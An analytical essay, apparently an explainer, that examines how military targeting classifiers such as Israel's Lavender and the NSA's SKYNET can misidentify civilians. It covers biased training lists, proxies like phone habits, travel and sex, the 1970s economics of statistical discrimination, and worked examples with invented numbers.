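In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, an interview about their research on Lavender, Woodcock and Rehak (2026) explain what the software's rating measures. Rehak, a computer scientist, says the software converts a person's statistical likeness to a few confirmed cases into a rating from 1 to 100. Woodcock, a legal scholar, says the rating covers membership of militant groups or closeness to them. A fighter's brother, for example, might be very close to a group without belonging to it. A rating of 80 would mean an 80%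 chance of being a fighter only if someone had checked the ratings against people's true status, and no public evidence shows that anyone did this across the whole scale.

No one has published a list of Lavender's features. The closest available source is *The Human-Machine Team*, a 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, who commanded Unit 8200 and wrote under his initials. It explains how to build a "target machine" that uses "hundreds and thousands" of features, and Abraham quotes several examples. A person's rating could rise because he was in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changed his phone every few months or often moved house. Sariel wrote that people would choose the features at first and that the machine would later identify features itself. He did not name Lavender, so these examples describe a very similar design and are not confirmed as Lavender's inputs.

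In the WhatsApp example, the list can affect a score in two ways. It supplies the labels, and it determines who counts as a "known militant" when the software calculates everyone else's features. A civilian would get points for joining a family chat that includes a cousin on the list, while a fighter would get none for being in a group with friends the military hasn't noticed.

Abraham's reporting also gives a reason to doubt that Israel's list was a fair sample. A senior officer he calls B. said of the junior operatives that "Israel didn't track them routinely" before the war. If so, the people available as training examples were probably more senior, or had drawn attention for some other reason, while the army wanted the model mainly to find juniors. Commanders and foot soldiers may well use their phones differently, so the list might have taught the model to recognise the kind of operative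 the army already knew how to find.

Sex raises a similar problem. According to Abraham's sources, the army assumed that the military wings had no women, and officers checked only that a suspected junior militant was male before approving an attack. If some women fought, a list compiled on the same assumption would have left them out, and a model trained on that list could not have revealed the mistake.

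### When civilians are on the list

One of Abraham's sources, who had worked with the data science team that trained Lavender, said the training data included people who were not fighters. "They used the term 'Hamas operative' loosely", he said. The team had included data on employees of Gaza's Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not regard as militants, and on civil defence workers, whose job is to put out fires and pull people from rubble.

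This problem needs a second term in the equation. If *m*(*x*) is the chance that a civilian with traits *x* has ended up on the list, then

P(labelled | *x*) = *e*(*x*) · P(fighter | *x*) + *m*(*x*) · P(civilian | *x*).

The second term can be large for people who resemble the listed civilians, even if none of them is involved in fighting. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 2,000 people in a town share the phone habits of emergency crews, with bursts of short calls at odd hours. None of them is a fighter, but 50 are on the list because whoever compiled it counted rescue workers as operatives. Another 4,000 people have phone habits common among fighters. Half of them are fighters, and 200 of those fighters are on the list.

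The model learns that people with the fighters' phone habits have a 5% chance of being listed, people with the emergency crews' habits have a 2.5% chance, and everyone else has a chance close to zero. With a list without errors, the emergency crews would have scored near zero too. Instead, the 50 wrong labels give the second-highest scores in the town to 2,000 civilians, including the emergency crews and any nurse or taxi driver who makes calls in the same way.

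Abraham's source made the same argument without the numbers. He said that training on the ministry's employees meant "including many people with a civilian communication profile as potential targets" when the army applied the model to the whole population. Other officers said that Lavender sometimes flagged police, civil defence workers and militants' relatives because their communication patterns were similar to those of known operatives. B. said the police and civil defence workers were flagged when the army lowered the threshold. This is what one would expect from the invented example, but it does not prove that the labels were the cause. Hamas governed the territory, so police officers might have talked to its fighters often enough to have similar communication patterns anyway.

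Some of the reported errors had a different cause. The system flagged people who shared a name and nickname with an operative, or who used a phone that had once belonged to one. In these cases the software may have linked a real operative's data to the wrong person, which a perfect list of fighters would not have prevented.

Even carefully applied labels can be loose if the definition of an operative is broad. Abraham quotes a source who asked whether someone counts as a Hamas operative if he draws no salary but helps "with all sorts of things", or if he used to belong and has since left. Human Rights Watch worries that Israeli authorities would define operatives broadly, because in the West Bank the military has banned Palestinian human rights organisations as terrorist groups and detained people merely for membership. Human Rights Watch does not claim to know that Lavender's developers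 used such definitions.

### What the 90% figure measured

The most widely repeated statistic about Lavender is that it was 90% accurate. According to Abraham's sources, about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people the system had selected. They found that it was right about affiliation with Hamas in 90% of cases, and the army then approved its sweeping use.

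The staff sampled people the system had already flagged, so the figure estimates precision, the share of flagged people who have the trait in question. It does not measure how many fighters the system missed. Sampling error is a minor concern. If the sample contained 300 people, chance would move the result by about three percentage points either way.

The definition of a correct answer is more troubling. Hamas ran ministries and a police force as well as a military wing, so a clerk could be affiliated with it without being a combatant. Abraham's article describes the 90% figure in one place as accuracy about affiliation with Hamas, but elsewhere reports that the remaining 10% did not belong to the military wing at all. If the checkers counted any affiliation as correct, the share of flagged people outside the military wing could have been well above 10%.

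The checkers may also have made the same mistakes as the model. If they used the training team's broad definition of an operative, they would have counted a flagged civil defence worker as a correct identification. If they relied on the intelligence files that had supplied the labels, their verdicts were not an independent check. The public accounts do not describe how the checkers made their decisions.

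The ten per cent figure also may not hold for the rest of the war, because precision depends on the threshold, which the army moved, and on the base rate, which could change as people died, fled or joined the fighting. Applying it to all 37,000 people gives 3,700, but that estimate is unreliable for the same reasons.

The Israeli military rejects much of this account. It told Abraham that it does not use artificial intelligence to incriminate targets and that an analyst must examine each one independently. It also denied that a kill list existed. In a published response to The Guardian, it said that it has no AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". It described what the newspaper had asked about as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack.

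That denial is hard to reconcile with the colonel's talk a year earlier, in which he described ranking people by how closely they resembled known militants. Both statements could be true if the database and the ranking tool were separate products, or if the military does not consider a similarity score a prediction. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, concluded that outsiders could not fully judge the reported claims without access to the military's systems. The colonel's talk is on record, while the claims about civil defence workers and the 90% sample come from anonymous officers, though they had direct experience of the system and some of them defended its use.

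### A targeting list that outsiders can read

Lavender's training list is secret, but a much older targeting database is open to researchers and shows how people get onto such a list. Douglass (2015), in *Understanding Civil War Violence through Military Intelligence*, analysed its 73,712 records of suspects from the Phoenix Program, which the South Vietnamese government ran with American support during the Vietnam War to break up the political organisation behind the insurgency. Local offices filled in worksheets on each suspect, and the police headquarters transferred these to punch cards and then to magnetic tape. The surviving file covers July 1970 to December 1972 and has up to 45 items on each person. Most of the suspects held civilian posts in the insurgents' organisation, so the file is not a list of fighters, and no evidence suggests that anyone trained a target classifier on it.

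Officials created 65% of the records only after the suspect had died, been captured or defected. The other 35% began as files on people still at large. Douglass compares these files to a growing wish list, which depended on whom analysts had bothered to enter. Slightly more than half of the people the program killed, captured or persuaded to defect had not been on any blacklist beforehand.

How people entered the file differed greatly by sex. The first two columns of figures below come from Douglass's tables, and the last is calculated from them.

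| Outcome | Share of male suspects | Share of female suspects | Women as a share of this group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still at large | 36% | 20% | about 14% |
| Killed | 25% | 6% | about 7% |
| Captured | 22% | 57% | about 44% |
| Defected | 16% | 17% | about 24% |

A developer drawing training examples from the same program in the same war would get a group that was 93% male by using the dead, but nearly half female by using the captured. Neither figure gives the share of women in the insurgency. Douglass cautions that the file covers only people the government had already targeted, and that estimating anyone's risk of becoming a target would require separate information about the whole rebel population.

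The outcome also depended on who found the suspect. Urban police were much more likely to arrest people than to kill them, whereas the militias that guarded villages and roads killed more. American and South Korean units reported few suspects to the database, probably because they had their own reporting channels. A model trained on these records might learn to treat living in a certain district as suspicious, when the difference actually came from which force patrolled there and how carefully it kept records.

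Missing ages also follow a pattern, because officials sometimes left out the age of people who died in the field without being questioned. Douglass's totals imply that about four in ten of the dead have no recorded age, compared with about one in ten of everyone else. If software treated a missing age as a feature, that feature would predict death. Dropping the incomplete records would remove a large part of the dead, and the ages of those who remained might not be typical.

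Lists also grow when suspects name people they know. Douglass traced one record to an official of a farmers' association, To Van Xiem, who gave himself up in March 1971. The security forces had never heard of him. His interrogation produced a 30-page report with the names and details of 52 other people. If officials add such names to a list, anyone who knew a defector who gave names is more likely to appear on it than an equally active rebel who did not. In a model trained on that list, contact with known suspects would be a strong predictor, partly because officials had obtained names through such contact.

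Douglass also trained a random forest, a machine-learning model, to tell the file's real records from artificial ones in which he had shuffled the values. The model could do this only by learning how the items of information in a record were related. The suspect's fate was the most informative about the rest of the record, and sex came second. This means that the insurgents gave men and women different jobs, or that the government treated them differently, or both. It does not mean that sex was good evidence of being a rebel, since everyone in the file was already a suspect.

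His most useful discovery was that a clerical error had labelled all 48,074 people who were already dead or in custody as "unconfirmed" suspects. The files on people at large recorded whether a suspect was "confirmed", meaning that three sources or one irrefutable source had identified him. The worksheet for the dead and detained did not record confirmation, and when someone converted the old tapes to a modern format, the blanks became "No". An earlier study by the political scientists Stathis Kalyvas and Matthew Kocher had used this field and found that confirmed suspects were much less likely to be killed, captured or induced to defect than unconfirmed ones. A classifier trained on the converted file would have learned that weak evidence against a suspect predicted his death or capture. It would also have passed a test on held-back records, because they contained the same error.

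## How movement, phone use and body shape stand in for hostility

Each training example pairs a label with a record of what the person did. In the best-documented case, an NSA search for couriers called SKYNET, that record came from phone networks. Slides published by The Intercept show the steps from raw phone records to a ranked list of suspects.

### From seven phones to a ranking

The analysts worked with phone identifiers, which the agency calls selectors. They knew each of the seven couriers by a pair of numbers, one for the phone line and one for the SIM card. They searched 55 million identifiers, all of which had appeared in Pakistan and never outside Pakistan and Afghanistan. An identifier does not always correspond to one person, since some people carry several SIM cards and some families share a phone. The analysts looked for strangers who used their phones in ways similar to the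 known couriers, and chose not to trace who had called those couriers.

The analysts used 80 features that described people's daily routines, social networks and travel. When they grouped phones by similarity across all 80, the couriers mostly ended up near one another.

The first detector measured how much each phone's data differed from the couriers' average. In early trials, it could be set to miss 10–20% of couriers and wrongly flag the same percentage of other phones. It did much worse when the analysts limited the comparison to the phones it would have to sort in practice, which had stayed in Pakistan and Afghanistan and had no link to the United States or its closest intelligence allies. When set to miss half the couriers, one version wrongly flagged 20% of random phones and another flagged 43%, compared with the 50% that would have been flagged by picking phones at random.

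The analysts then tried a random forest, a set of decision trees, often hundreds, each grown from a different random sample of the training phones. At each branch, the algorithm tests a few randomly chosen features and picks the cut-off that best separates couriers from everyone else, such as "more than 40 masts in a month". It keeps splitting until each group is nearly all couriers or nearly all others. A phone's score is the share of trees that classify it as a courier's. Because each cut-off applies only to the phones that reached that branch, the forest can learn combinations that an average would obscure, such as many masts together with few outgoing calls.

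The random forest had a false alarm rate of 0.18%, so about 180 of the 100,000 random phones scored at least as high as the courier with the middle score of the seven. After the analysts added more training examples, the rate fell to 0.008%, or eight phones.

Another measure on the same slide, the mean reciprocal rank, moved the other way. It is the average of 1 divided by each courier's rank, so a courier ranked first counts as 1 and a courier ranked tenth counts as 1/10. It fell from about 1/10 to 1/14, which suggests that the highest-ranked couriers slipped a little while those in the middle rose.

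The slides also compare the forest with chance by counting how many of its 100 highest-scoring phones the agency was already monitoring. The first version's "7x improvement over random performance" rests on a single monitored phone, since 100 phones picked at random would include 0.13 on average. The improved version's top 100 included six. The same baseline implies that the agency was already monitoring about one active phone in 800, or some 70,000 if the rate held across all 55 million.

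### What the rates mean for 55 million phones

Across all 55 million identifiers, the improved rate of 0.008% would produce about 4,400 false alarms, compared with the 99,000 that Popular Science calculated for the first version. Whether that is small depends on how many couriers there were. The table shows what share of the flagged phones would belong to couriers if the forest found half of the couriers.

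| Couriers among the 55 million | Precision at 0.18% | Precision at 0.008% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 5% | 53% |

Al-Qaeda's leaders were in hiding and are unlikely to have used thousands of couriers, so the upper rows are more plausible. In that case, even the better model would have been wrong about at least nine in ten of the phones it flagged. It could still be very useful to an agency choosing whom to investigate, because it would have narrowed 55 million phones to a few thousand. But a flag would be very weak evidence that the owner of any one phone was a courier.

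### Travel that looked "interesting"

The rate is lower partly because of how the analysts found their extra examples. They searched the agency's intelligence reports for the word "courier", collected the phone numbers in those reports, and kept the mobile numbers with "interesting" travel patterns. The slides do not define "interesting". A number in such a report might belong to a courier, but also to his brother or to someone the report cleared.

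The travel filter adds circular reasoning to the problem of a selective list. The analysts were trying to learn how couriers travel, but they had already used travel to decide who counted as a courier. A courier who carried messages across a single town would have dropped out of the training data, and the forest would have learned that couriers make long or unusual journeys partly because the analysts had kept only people who did.

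The slides don't make clear whether the analysts tested the model on the seven original couriers alone or also on some of the new phones. If they used only the original seven, the added examples did help the model pick out those couriers. If they included new phones, they were partly testing whether the model could reproduce their own filter, which would have inflated the result. Either way, the test could not show how many couriers with unremarkable travel habits the model would miss.

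The assumption that the random phones belonged to non-targets probably did less harm, and may have made the model look worse than it was. If 5,000 of the 55 million phones belonged to couriers, a random sample of 100,000 would contain about nine of them, and some of the eight "false alarms" could have been correct. If there were only 500 couriers, the sample would contain about one. The bigger problem was that nobody investigated the people behind the random phones, so the analysts never learned which civilians the model confused with couriers.

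One of the people it ranked highly did become public.

### Ahmed Zaidan

Zaidan, the reporter whose phone had scored so highly, was Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The slide lists him as a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, but he told The Intercept (2015) that he "absolutely" denied belonging to either. His work had required close contact with militants for years. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden more than once, received taped messages from him, and reported on his son's wedding. Peter Bergen, a journalist who had also interviewed bin Laden, said that by that standard any reporter who spent time with al-Qaeda would be suspect.

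Agreement between two sources is strong evidence only if they don't share a cause. The model ranked Zaidan near the top without using the known couriers' contacts, and the government had already put him in its terrorism database, so the agency could have read the result as a success. However, reporting on militants could have put Zaidan in the database and also produced the journeys that the model scored. The slides do not explain why he was in the database.

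His phone may still have been worth watching. Bin Laden warned, in letters that American forces took from his compound, that someone might be monitoring journalists, "especially Ahmad Zaydan of Al Jazeera", and might hide a tracking chip in their belongings. A reporter who meets a hidden leader can lead an intelligence agency to him without being a member of any group. A high SKYNET score might therefore have been useful for finding al-Qaeda's leaders without showing whether the person with the score was a lawful target.

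The other phones that the agency took as confirmation also belonged to a mixed group of people. The visible part of the list included people with supposed links to al-Qaeda and the Taliban, members of Pakistan's intelligence service, and someone described only as a "Sikh Extremist".

### Whether a score ever led to a strike

The slides drew little technical criticism until 2016, when the technology site Ars Technica asked Patrick Ball about them. Ball directs research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a non-profit that uses statistics to study human rights abuses. He told SC Magazine that the random forest was a good algorithm, but that the NSA had trained it on too little data, which was also unrepresentative, and had not validated it adequately.

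Ball's harshest comment, which Popular Science quoted, was that the agency's assessment was worthless if it had tested the model on the same records it used for training. This criticism does not apply to the couriers, because the analysts held each one out. It may apply to the random phones, since the slides contain no mention of holding any out. A forest tends to give a low score to a phone it was trained on as "not a courier", so reusing those phones would make false alarms look rarer than they would be among the other 54.9 million. Ball's complaint about the seven examples applies in either case.

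Some of the press coverage went further than the slides, calling the seven couriers "known terrorists" and suggesting that officials might have used the scores to choose people for drone strikes. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* called it unlikely that officials used SKYNET alone to select targets, and more probable that phone analysis was one of several sources that reached analysts and commanders. Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* noted that the programme might only have supported surveillance. A second set of NSA slides, also published by The Intercept, fits this reading. The slides describe a "human in the loop" who evaluates and prioritises the travel reports, and they list the courier models as one tool among many.

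Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata". Metadata are records of calls and locations, not of what people say, and Hayden was talking about their use in general. An army can use them to locate a man it has already identified by other means, which is very different from using them to decide that an unknown man is an enemy.

Zaidan and another journalist, Bilal Abdul Kareem, sued the US government, alleging that it had put them on a list of people it had decided to kill. The Nuhanovic Foundation's reparations database lists the case as *Zaidan and Kareem et al vs Donald J. Trump et al*. On 13 June 2018 a federal court in Washington dismissed Zaidan's claims. The judge accepted for the sake of argument that he was on a SKYNET list, but found it speculative to infer that he was also on a kill list. Zaidan had not alleged that the United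 States had attacked anyone on the SKYNET list. The ruling concerned what he could plausibly allege without access to secret files, so it does not show that the lists were unconnected.

No public evidence shows that a SKYNET score led directly to a strike. The more realistic danger is that a score changes how much weight other evidence is given. Just Security's article warns that, where informants are scarce, a judgement based on metadata could in practice replace an assessment of whether someone had taken part in hostilities.

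### Who else moves like a courier

The second set of slides is more explicit than the first about what the agency found suspicious. In it, the agency asks who has travelled from Peshawar to Faisalabad or Lahore and back in the past month, whom they call on arrival, and who visits Peshawar "every other Sunday". One page, about travel between two of Pakistan's largest cities, is titled "What Suspicious Selectors Were Seen Traveling Between Peshawar and Lahore?" The table pairs some of these behaviours with examples of civilians who might share them.

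| Behaviour on the NSA's list | Civilians who might show it |
|---|---|
| Repeated trips between the same cities | Bus and lorry drivers, traders, reporters |
| Overnight trips and visits to airports | Aid workers, salesmen, migrant workers |
| Frequent swapping of SIM cards or handsets | People chasing cheaper rates, families sharing a phone |
| Little use, with incoming calls only | People who cannot afford to make calls |
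| Frequently switching the phone off | People without reliable electricity |
| Similar routes to another suspect | Passengers on the same bus |

Couriers may well do all of these things more often than other people. But drivers and traders far outnumber couriers, and an average error rate doesn't show how often they in particular are wrongly flagged. If 275,000 of the 55 million phones belonged to people who travel between cities for work, and all of the better model's 4,400 false alarms were among them, their false positive rate would be 1.6%, or 200 times the average. Nobody knows how the false alarms were distributed, but a model that flags unusual travel is unlikely to make mistakes evenly across the population.

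In *Predicting customer's gender and age depending on mobile phone data*, Al-Zuabi, Jafar and Aljoumaa (2019), researchers in Syria, used software to find customers with abnormal behaviour, such as more than 60 calls a day. They later learned that the customers' jobs explained it. They could find this out because they had customer information that was not in the call records.

The precautions aid workers take to stay safe can also make them look like a military unit in data without names or purposes. Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* points out that aid workers often travel in convoys and armoured vehicles, work from guarded compounds, carry a lot of communications equipment and keep in regular contact with armed groups.

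### Sex and age in phone records

Phone records also contain information about who is using the phone. Al-Zuabi and colleagues trained their models on about 18,000 customers of the network SyriaTel, using 220 features that covered calls, texts, movement, tariffs and subscriptions. They left out the sex and age on the contract because the person who signs for a line often isn't the one who uses it. Felbo, Sundsøy and colleagues (2015), in *Modeling the Temporal Nature of Human Behavior for Demographics Prediction*, used records from 150,000 people in a Western European country and gave their model only the amount and timing of calls and texts, without locations. Jahani, Sundsøy and colleagues (2017), in *Improving official statistics in emerging markets*, wanted to help relief agencies estimate how many women were in a displaced population. They studied two countries, one of them in South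 Asia.

| Study | Place | Correct on sex | Correct if it always guessed the commoner sex | Correct on age, in three groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al-Zuabi and colleagues | Syria | 85.6% | 64% | 65.5% |
| Felbo and colleagues | Western Europe | 79.7% | 56% | 63.1% |
| Jahani and colleagues | South Asia | 74.5% | about 71% | Not tested there |

The South Asian result looks worse than it is when compared with guessing "man" every time, because that guess identifies no women. The model correctly identified 67% of the women and 76% of the men, and its overall accuracy rose to 79.7% for its most confident predictions.

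The five most useful features in that country included how much time a person spent at home on weekdays and how widely their activity was spread across phone masts, which is similar to the mast count in the SKYNET slides. No movement feature was in the top five in the European country. Movement is probably more useful for predicting a person's sex where men and women lead more separate lives.

Not every suspicious habit is more common among men. In the South Asian data, men started a far larger share of their weekend night calls than women did, and Jahani and colleagues cite research from Rwanda in which women mostly received calls during the day because making calls cost money. A rule that flags phones with "incoming calls only" might therefore pick out women, or poor people of either sex, more often than men.

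Movement alone is a much weaker guide in some places. Uğurel, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Predicting Sociodemographics from Mobility Signals*, studied travel surveys from the Seattle area and found that no measure of movement had a correlation with sex as large as 0.08, where 1 is a perfect match. Men cycled and travelled alone only slightly more than women. Age had a correlation of about 0.5 with the share of trips to school, but that measure mostly identifies children. The researchers warn that these relationships depend heavily on place.

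*What Personal Information Improves LLM-Based Next-Location Prediction?* (2026) also found that movement traces only weakly predict sex and age. A model using the traces would rank a random member of one group above a random member of the other about 55% of the time for sex and for being 40 or older, compared with 71% for having an above-average income, where 50% is chance. Such guesses have become easier to attempt, however. *HiCoTraj* (2025) describes a method in which a language model infers someone's age, sex and income from a written summary of their movements, without any labelled examples to learn from.

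SKYNET's features, particularly those based on outgoing calls, could have carried some information about sex, but sex cannot explain most of the model's performance. If all seven couriers were men and half of Pakistan's phones belonged to men, identifying every user's sex correctly would only halve the false alarms. Adding age might cut them to about a quarter. The model cut them almost 300-fold compared with chance, and most of that reduction must have come from habits that few men share, such as travelling particular routes.

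### Bodies on video

Video makes sex and age easier to guess because the body is visible. Computer-vision researchers have trained models to infer both from a person's gait and silhouette. A common method cuts the walker's outline out of each frame and averages the outlines over one stride. The averaged image shows the person's build, arm swing, step length and the shape of their clothes. Children's proportions distinguish them from adults, and where men and women dress very differently, clothing alone may reveal sex.

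Most of this research uses people walking past a camera at ground level. A drone films from above and far away, so laboratory accuracy is a poor guide to accuracy in war. In Uruzgan in 2010, an experienced American crew with hours of video mistook adolescents for military-aged men. The SKYNET slides deal only with phone records, and no public evidence shows that a target classifier has scored people by their gait. But a model trained on drone video could learn to use build and clothing even if no one intended it to, because both are visible in the footage.

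### The Kabul strike

On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American troops at Kabul airport, a US drone attacked a car in the city. Just Security's article on protected emblems recounts that the strike killed an aid worker, Zemari Ahmadi, and nine other civilians, seven of them children. Analysts had watched Ahmadi run errands and load his car with containers of water, which they believed were explosives.

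An official investigation blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to fit new observations to an existing belief. Everything Ahmadi did was consistent with preparing an attack, since a bomber also drives across a city, makes stops and loads heavy containers. The analysts were expecting a car bomb, so each errand seemed to confirm it, although the errands fit aid work just as well.

The same article suggests that an algorithm may have flagged the car. It reports that Maven, a Pentagon programme that applies AI to surveillance video, could search for activity resembling earlier car bombings. According to the article, though, nobody outside the military can know how it chose the target, so the algorithm's role is speculation. The analysts' expectations are enough to explain the mistake.

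Training data could have biased a classifier much as fear of another airport bombing could bias a person. Its examples of people loading containers into cars might have come mostly from files on past bombings, since few people would have thought to add videos of someone fetching water. The model would then have learned to treat loading a car as a sign of a bomb.

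## Why weak evidence about a person gives weight to group averages

The analysts who watched Zemari Ahmadi in Kabul could not see whether his containers held water or explosives, and because they feared another bombing, they concluded that the containers held explosives. When evidence about a person is weak, people rely on what they believe about others like him. A model trained to be accurate similarly relies on the averages in its training data.

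In the 1970s, economists worked out the mathematics of what they called statistical discrimination, which means judging an individual partly by a group's average because evidence about the individual is weak. They wanted to explain why employers might treat equally capable people differently. Statistical discrimination can happen without prejudice, so a target classifier could treat being a man of fighting age as evidence of being a combatant even if its developers were fair-minded and all its labels were correct.

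### Discrimination without dislike

In an older explanation of hiring discrimination, which Gary Becker published in 1957, an employer turns away good workers because he dislikes their group, even though this costs him money. *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets* (Aigner and Cain, 1977) describes what he gets in return as a "psychic gain". More information about a worker's abilities would not change his mind, because he is acting on his dislike of the group.

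Phelps (1972), in *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism*, considered employers who discriminate without disliking the people they reject. He compared them to a traveller choosing between the hotel restaurant and somewhere else in a strange town. If the traveller thinks the hotel is the worse choice at least half the time, and finding out is too much trouble, it makes sense to always eat elsewhere, even though he will sometimes miss a better meal. An employer who thinks women are less qualified on average, and cannot cheaply assess each applicant, may reject them by the same reasoning. He then uses sex as a proxy for qualifications he has not measured. Phelps did not claim that most discrimination works this way, and he warned that it is "no less damaging to its victims for being statistical".

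Kenneth Arrow's 1973 model put more weight on the cost of finding out whether a worker is skilled. Fang and Moro (2010) explain in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action* that a firm in this model pays a fixed sum to test each worker. If few members of a group are skilled, the firm pays for many tests to find each skilled worker, and it recovers the money by offering that group's skilled workers lower wages. Arrow also showed how a firm's belief that few members of a group are skilled can become self-fulfilling.

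Intelligence agencies also have to spend resources on each investigation. If one man in 25 is a fighter but only one in 1,000 of everyone else, an agency picking people at random would have to investigate about 25 men to find a fighter, or about 1,000 other people. An agency short of analysts would therefore investigate men, regardless of its attitude toward them.

### How noise shifts weight to the group

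Aigner and Cain set out Phelps's model in its simplest form. An employer wants to know an applicant's skill but sees only a test score, which equals the skill plus a random error. If skills and errors both follow a bell curve, the best estimate is

estimated skill = (1 − γ) × group mean + γ × individual signal.

The individual signal here is the test score, and γ is its reliability, a number between 0 and 1. It is the share of the variation in a group's scores that comes from real differences in skill:

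γ = variance of skill / (variance of skill + variance of error).

Suppose two applicants both score 80, but one belongs to a group that averages 60 and the other to a group that averages 50. Within each group, skill has a standard deviation of 10 points, so most people are within about 10 points of the average. If the test's errors have a standard deviation of 20 points, γ is 0.2 and the best estimates of the applicants' skill are 64 and 56. The employer rates one applicant 8 points above the other despite their equal scores. With a much better test, whose errors have a standard deviation of about 3.3 points, γ is 0.9 and the estimates are 78 and 77.

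The group matters more with the poor test because a very high score on it is probably due in part to luck. The employer should therefore guess that the applicant's real skill is below the score and closer to their group's average. The group would make no difference if the test were perfect, but if the test were useless, γ would be 0 and everyone in a group would get the same estimate.

The crudest signature reported from the drone campaign, a military-age male in an area of known terrorist activity, resembles a useless test. It gives an officer no evidence to distinguish one such man from another, so his estimate for each is whatever he believes about men in that area. If he believes that most are fighters, he may see every man there as a target.

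Aigner and Cain doubted that judging people by group averages could be clearly distinguished from judging them on their own characteristics. They asked whether a test score is a person's own characteristic or refers to everyone with that score. The same question applies to phone data. If a man's phone used 40 masts in a month, that is evidence about whether he is a fighter only because of what is known about other people whose phones used 40 masts. A classifier compares people with groups whichever features it uses, but "men aged 20 to 40" is a much broader group than "people who make this journey at night and swap SIM cards afterwards".

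### The same behaviour, different probabilities

Combatant status is a yes-or-no question rather than a score out of 100, so the calculation uses Bayes' rule:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the person is a fighter than if he is a civilian. The odds before considering the evidence come from the group's base rate.

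Suppose, with invented numbers, that 4% of military-age men and 0.1% of everyone else are fighters. In both groups, 40% of fighters and 2% of civilians make repeated night journeys towards a border, so a fighter is 20 times as likely as a civilian to make them. Among 100,000 military-age men, 1,600 fighters and 1,920 civilians would make these journeys, so a man who makes them has about a 45% chance of being a fighter. Among 100,000 other people, 40 fighters and 1,998 civilians would make them, so the chance is about 2%.

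| How many times likelier the evidence is for a fighter | Chance that a military-age man is a fighter | Chance that another person is a fighter |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 4% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 45% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 50% |
| 100,000 | 99.98% | 99% |

In the job example, a better test steadily closed the gap between the two applicants, but here the gap grows at first. The man's odds of being a fighter are always about 42 times the other person's, and the two percentages converge only when the evidence is so strong that both are close to 100%. When a status is rare, age and sex can still have a large influence even when the other evidence sounds overwhelming. By the NSA's own figures, its improved courier model was about 6,250 times more likely to flag a courier's phone than a random one. In the invented population, evidence of that strength would put the probability of being a fighter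 at about 99.6% for a man and 86% for anyone else.

Fang and Moro describe a model by the economists Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury in which a firm gives a worker a demanding job only if the likelihood ratio is high enough. The required ratio depends on the share of qualified people in the worker's group and how much the firm loses from a mistake. With these probabilities, an officer who applied one standard to everybody, flagging anyone more likely than not to be a fighter, would also need different amounts of evidence for different groups. To flag a military-age man, he would need evidence more than 24 times as likely to appear if the man is a fighter as if he is not. To flag anyone else, he would need evidence more than 999 times as likely.

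With a lower threshold of 40%, the officer would flag a man for the night journeys alone. The officer would wrongly flag all 1,920 civilian men who made them, but none of the 1,998 other civilians who did. The officer would also miss all 40 fighters among the women, children and older men who made the journeys.

### What training for accuracy does

Training leads a model to the same probabilities without anyone writing down Bayes' rule. Suppose military-age men are a quarter of the invented population. A model trained only on the night journeys has to give everyone who makes them the same score. The most accurate score is about 18%, which is too low for the men and too high for everyone else. Adding age and sex lets the model give the men 45% and the others 2%.

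A common way to measure a model's error is to square the difference between each score and the truth, counting a fighter as 1 and a civilian as 0. Among the people who make the journeys, adding age and sex cuts the average squared error by about 30%. Training adjusts a model to reduce its error, so the model will use these two features if it can, even if nobody dislikes men or tells it to give them higher scores.

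Phelps mentioned that the Boston Symphony Orchestra auditioned musicians behind an opaque screen. The screen works if listeners cannot guess a player's sex from the music. Removing the age and sex columns from a target classifier is less reliable, because the model could use travel and phone data as proxies for age and sex and recover part of the 30% reduction in error.

*Fairness and Nondiscrimination in AI Systems* (Voeneky, Kellmeyer and colleagues, 2022) includes a chapter arguing that the ethical problems of computer profiling come from statistical judgement in general, not from the computer, which mainly changes the scale and predictive power. That seems right for this part of the problem. An experienced officer with the same statistics might also suspect the man more, but the officer could not apply the rule to millions of people in an afternoon.

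The weight a model gives to age and sex depends on what other data it has. If it had a reliable record of who had carried out attacks, age and sex would add almost nothing. *When Less Is More* argues that even small inconsistencies in judgement can make predictions that use group membership less accurate than predictions that ignore it. This objection applies more to people than to software, which uses the same weights every time. But if developers have only a few labelled examples of fighters, the weights may be badly wrong, and a simpler model could do better.

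### When the evidence is better for one group

So far we have assumed that behaviour is equally informative about everyone. Aigner and Cain thought this assumption unrealistic for employment. They cited research in which the Scholastic Aptitude Test, an American college entrance exam, predicted black students' grades less reliably than white students'. If two groups have the same average ability but a test is less reliable for one of them, employers will give that group's high scorers less credit and mark its low scorers down less.

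The two effects can cancel out in average pay, but not if employers hire only applicants above a cut-off. In Aigner and Cain's extreme example, white and black applicants are equally able, but a test is perfect for white applicants and useless for black ones. If the employer wants people with above-average ability, half the white applicants get jobs and none of the black applicants do.

Unlike a job applicant, a civilian is safer when overlooked by a classifier. Weak evidence could therefore protect people, provided the model has learned that it is weak. Suppose that 1% of city residents and 1% of travelling traders are fighters, and that 40% of the fighters in each group make long, irregular journeys. Among civilians, 1% of city residents and 8% of traders make such journeys. Someone who makes them then has a 29% chance of being a fighter if they are a city resident, but only a 5% chance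 if they are a trader.

If the groups are the same size and the model has no data on who is a trader, it will give both kinds of traveller a score of about 8%. That is too high for the traders, because the model cannot account for the innocent reason for their journeys. Information about groups can therefore protect civilians as well as put them at risk. Removing every feature that describes a group would also remove those that explain suspicious-looking behaviour.

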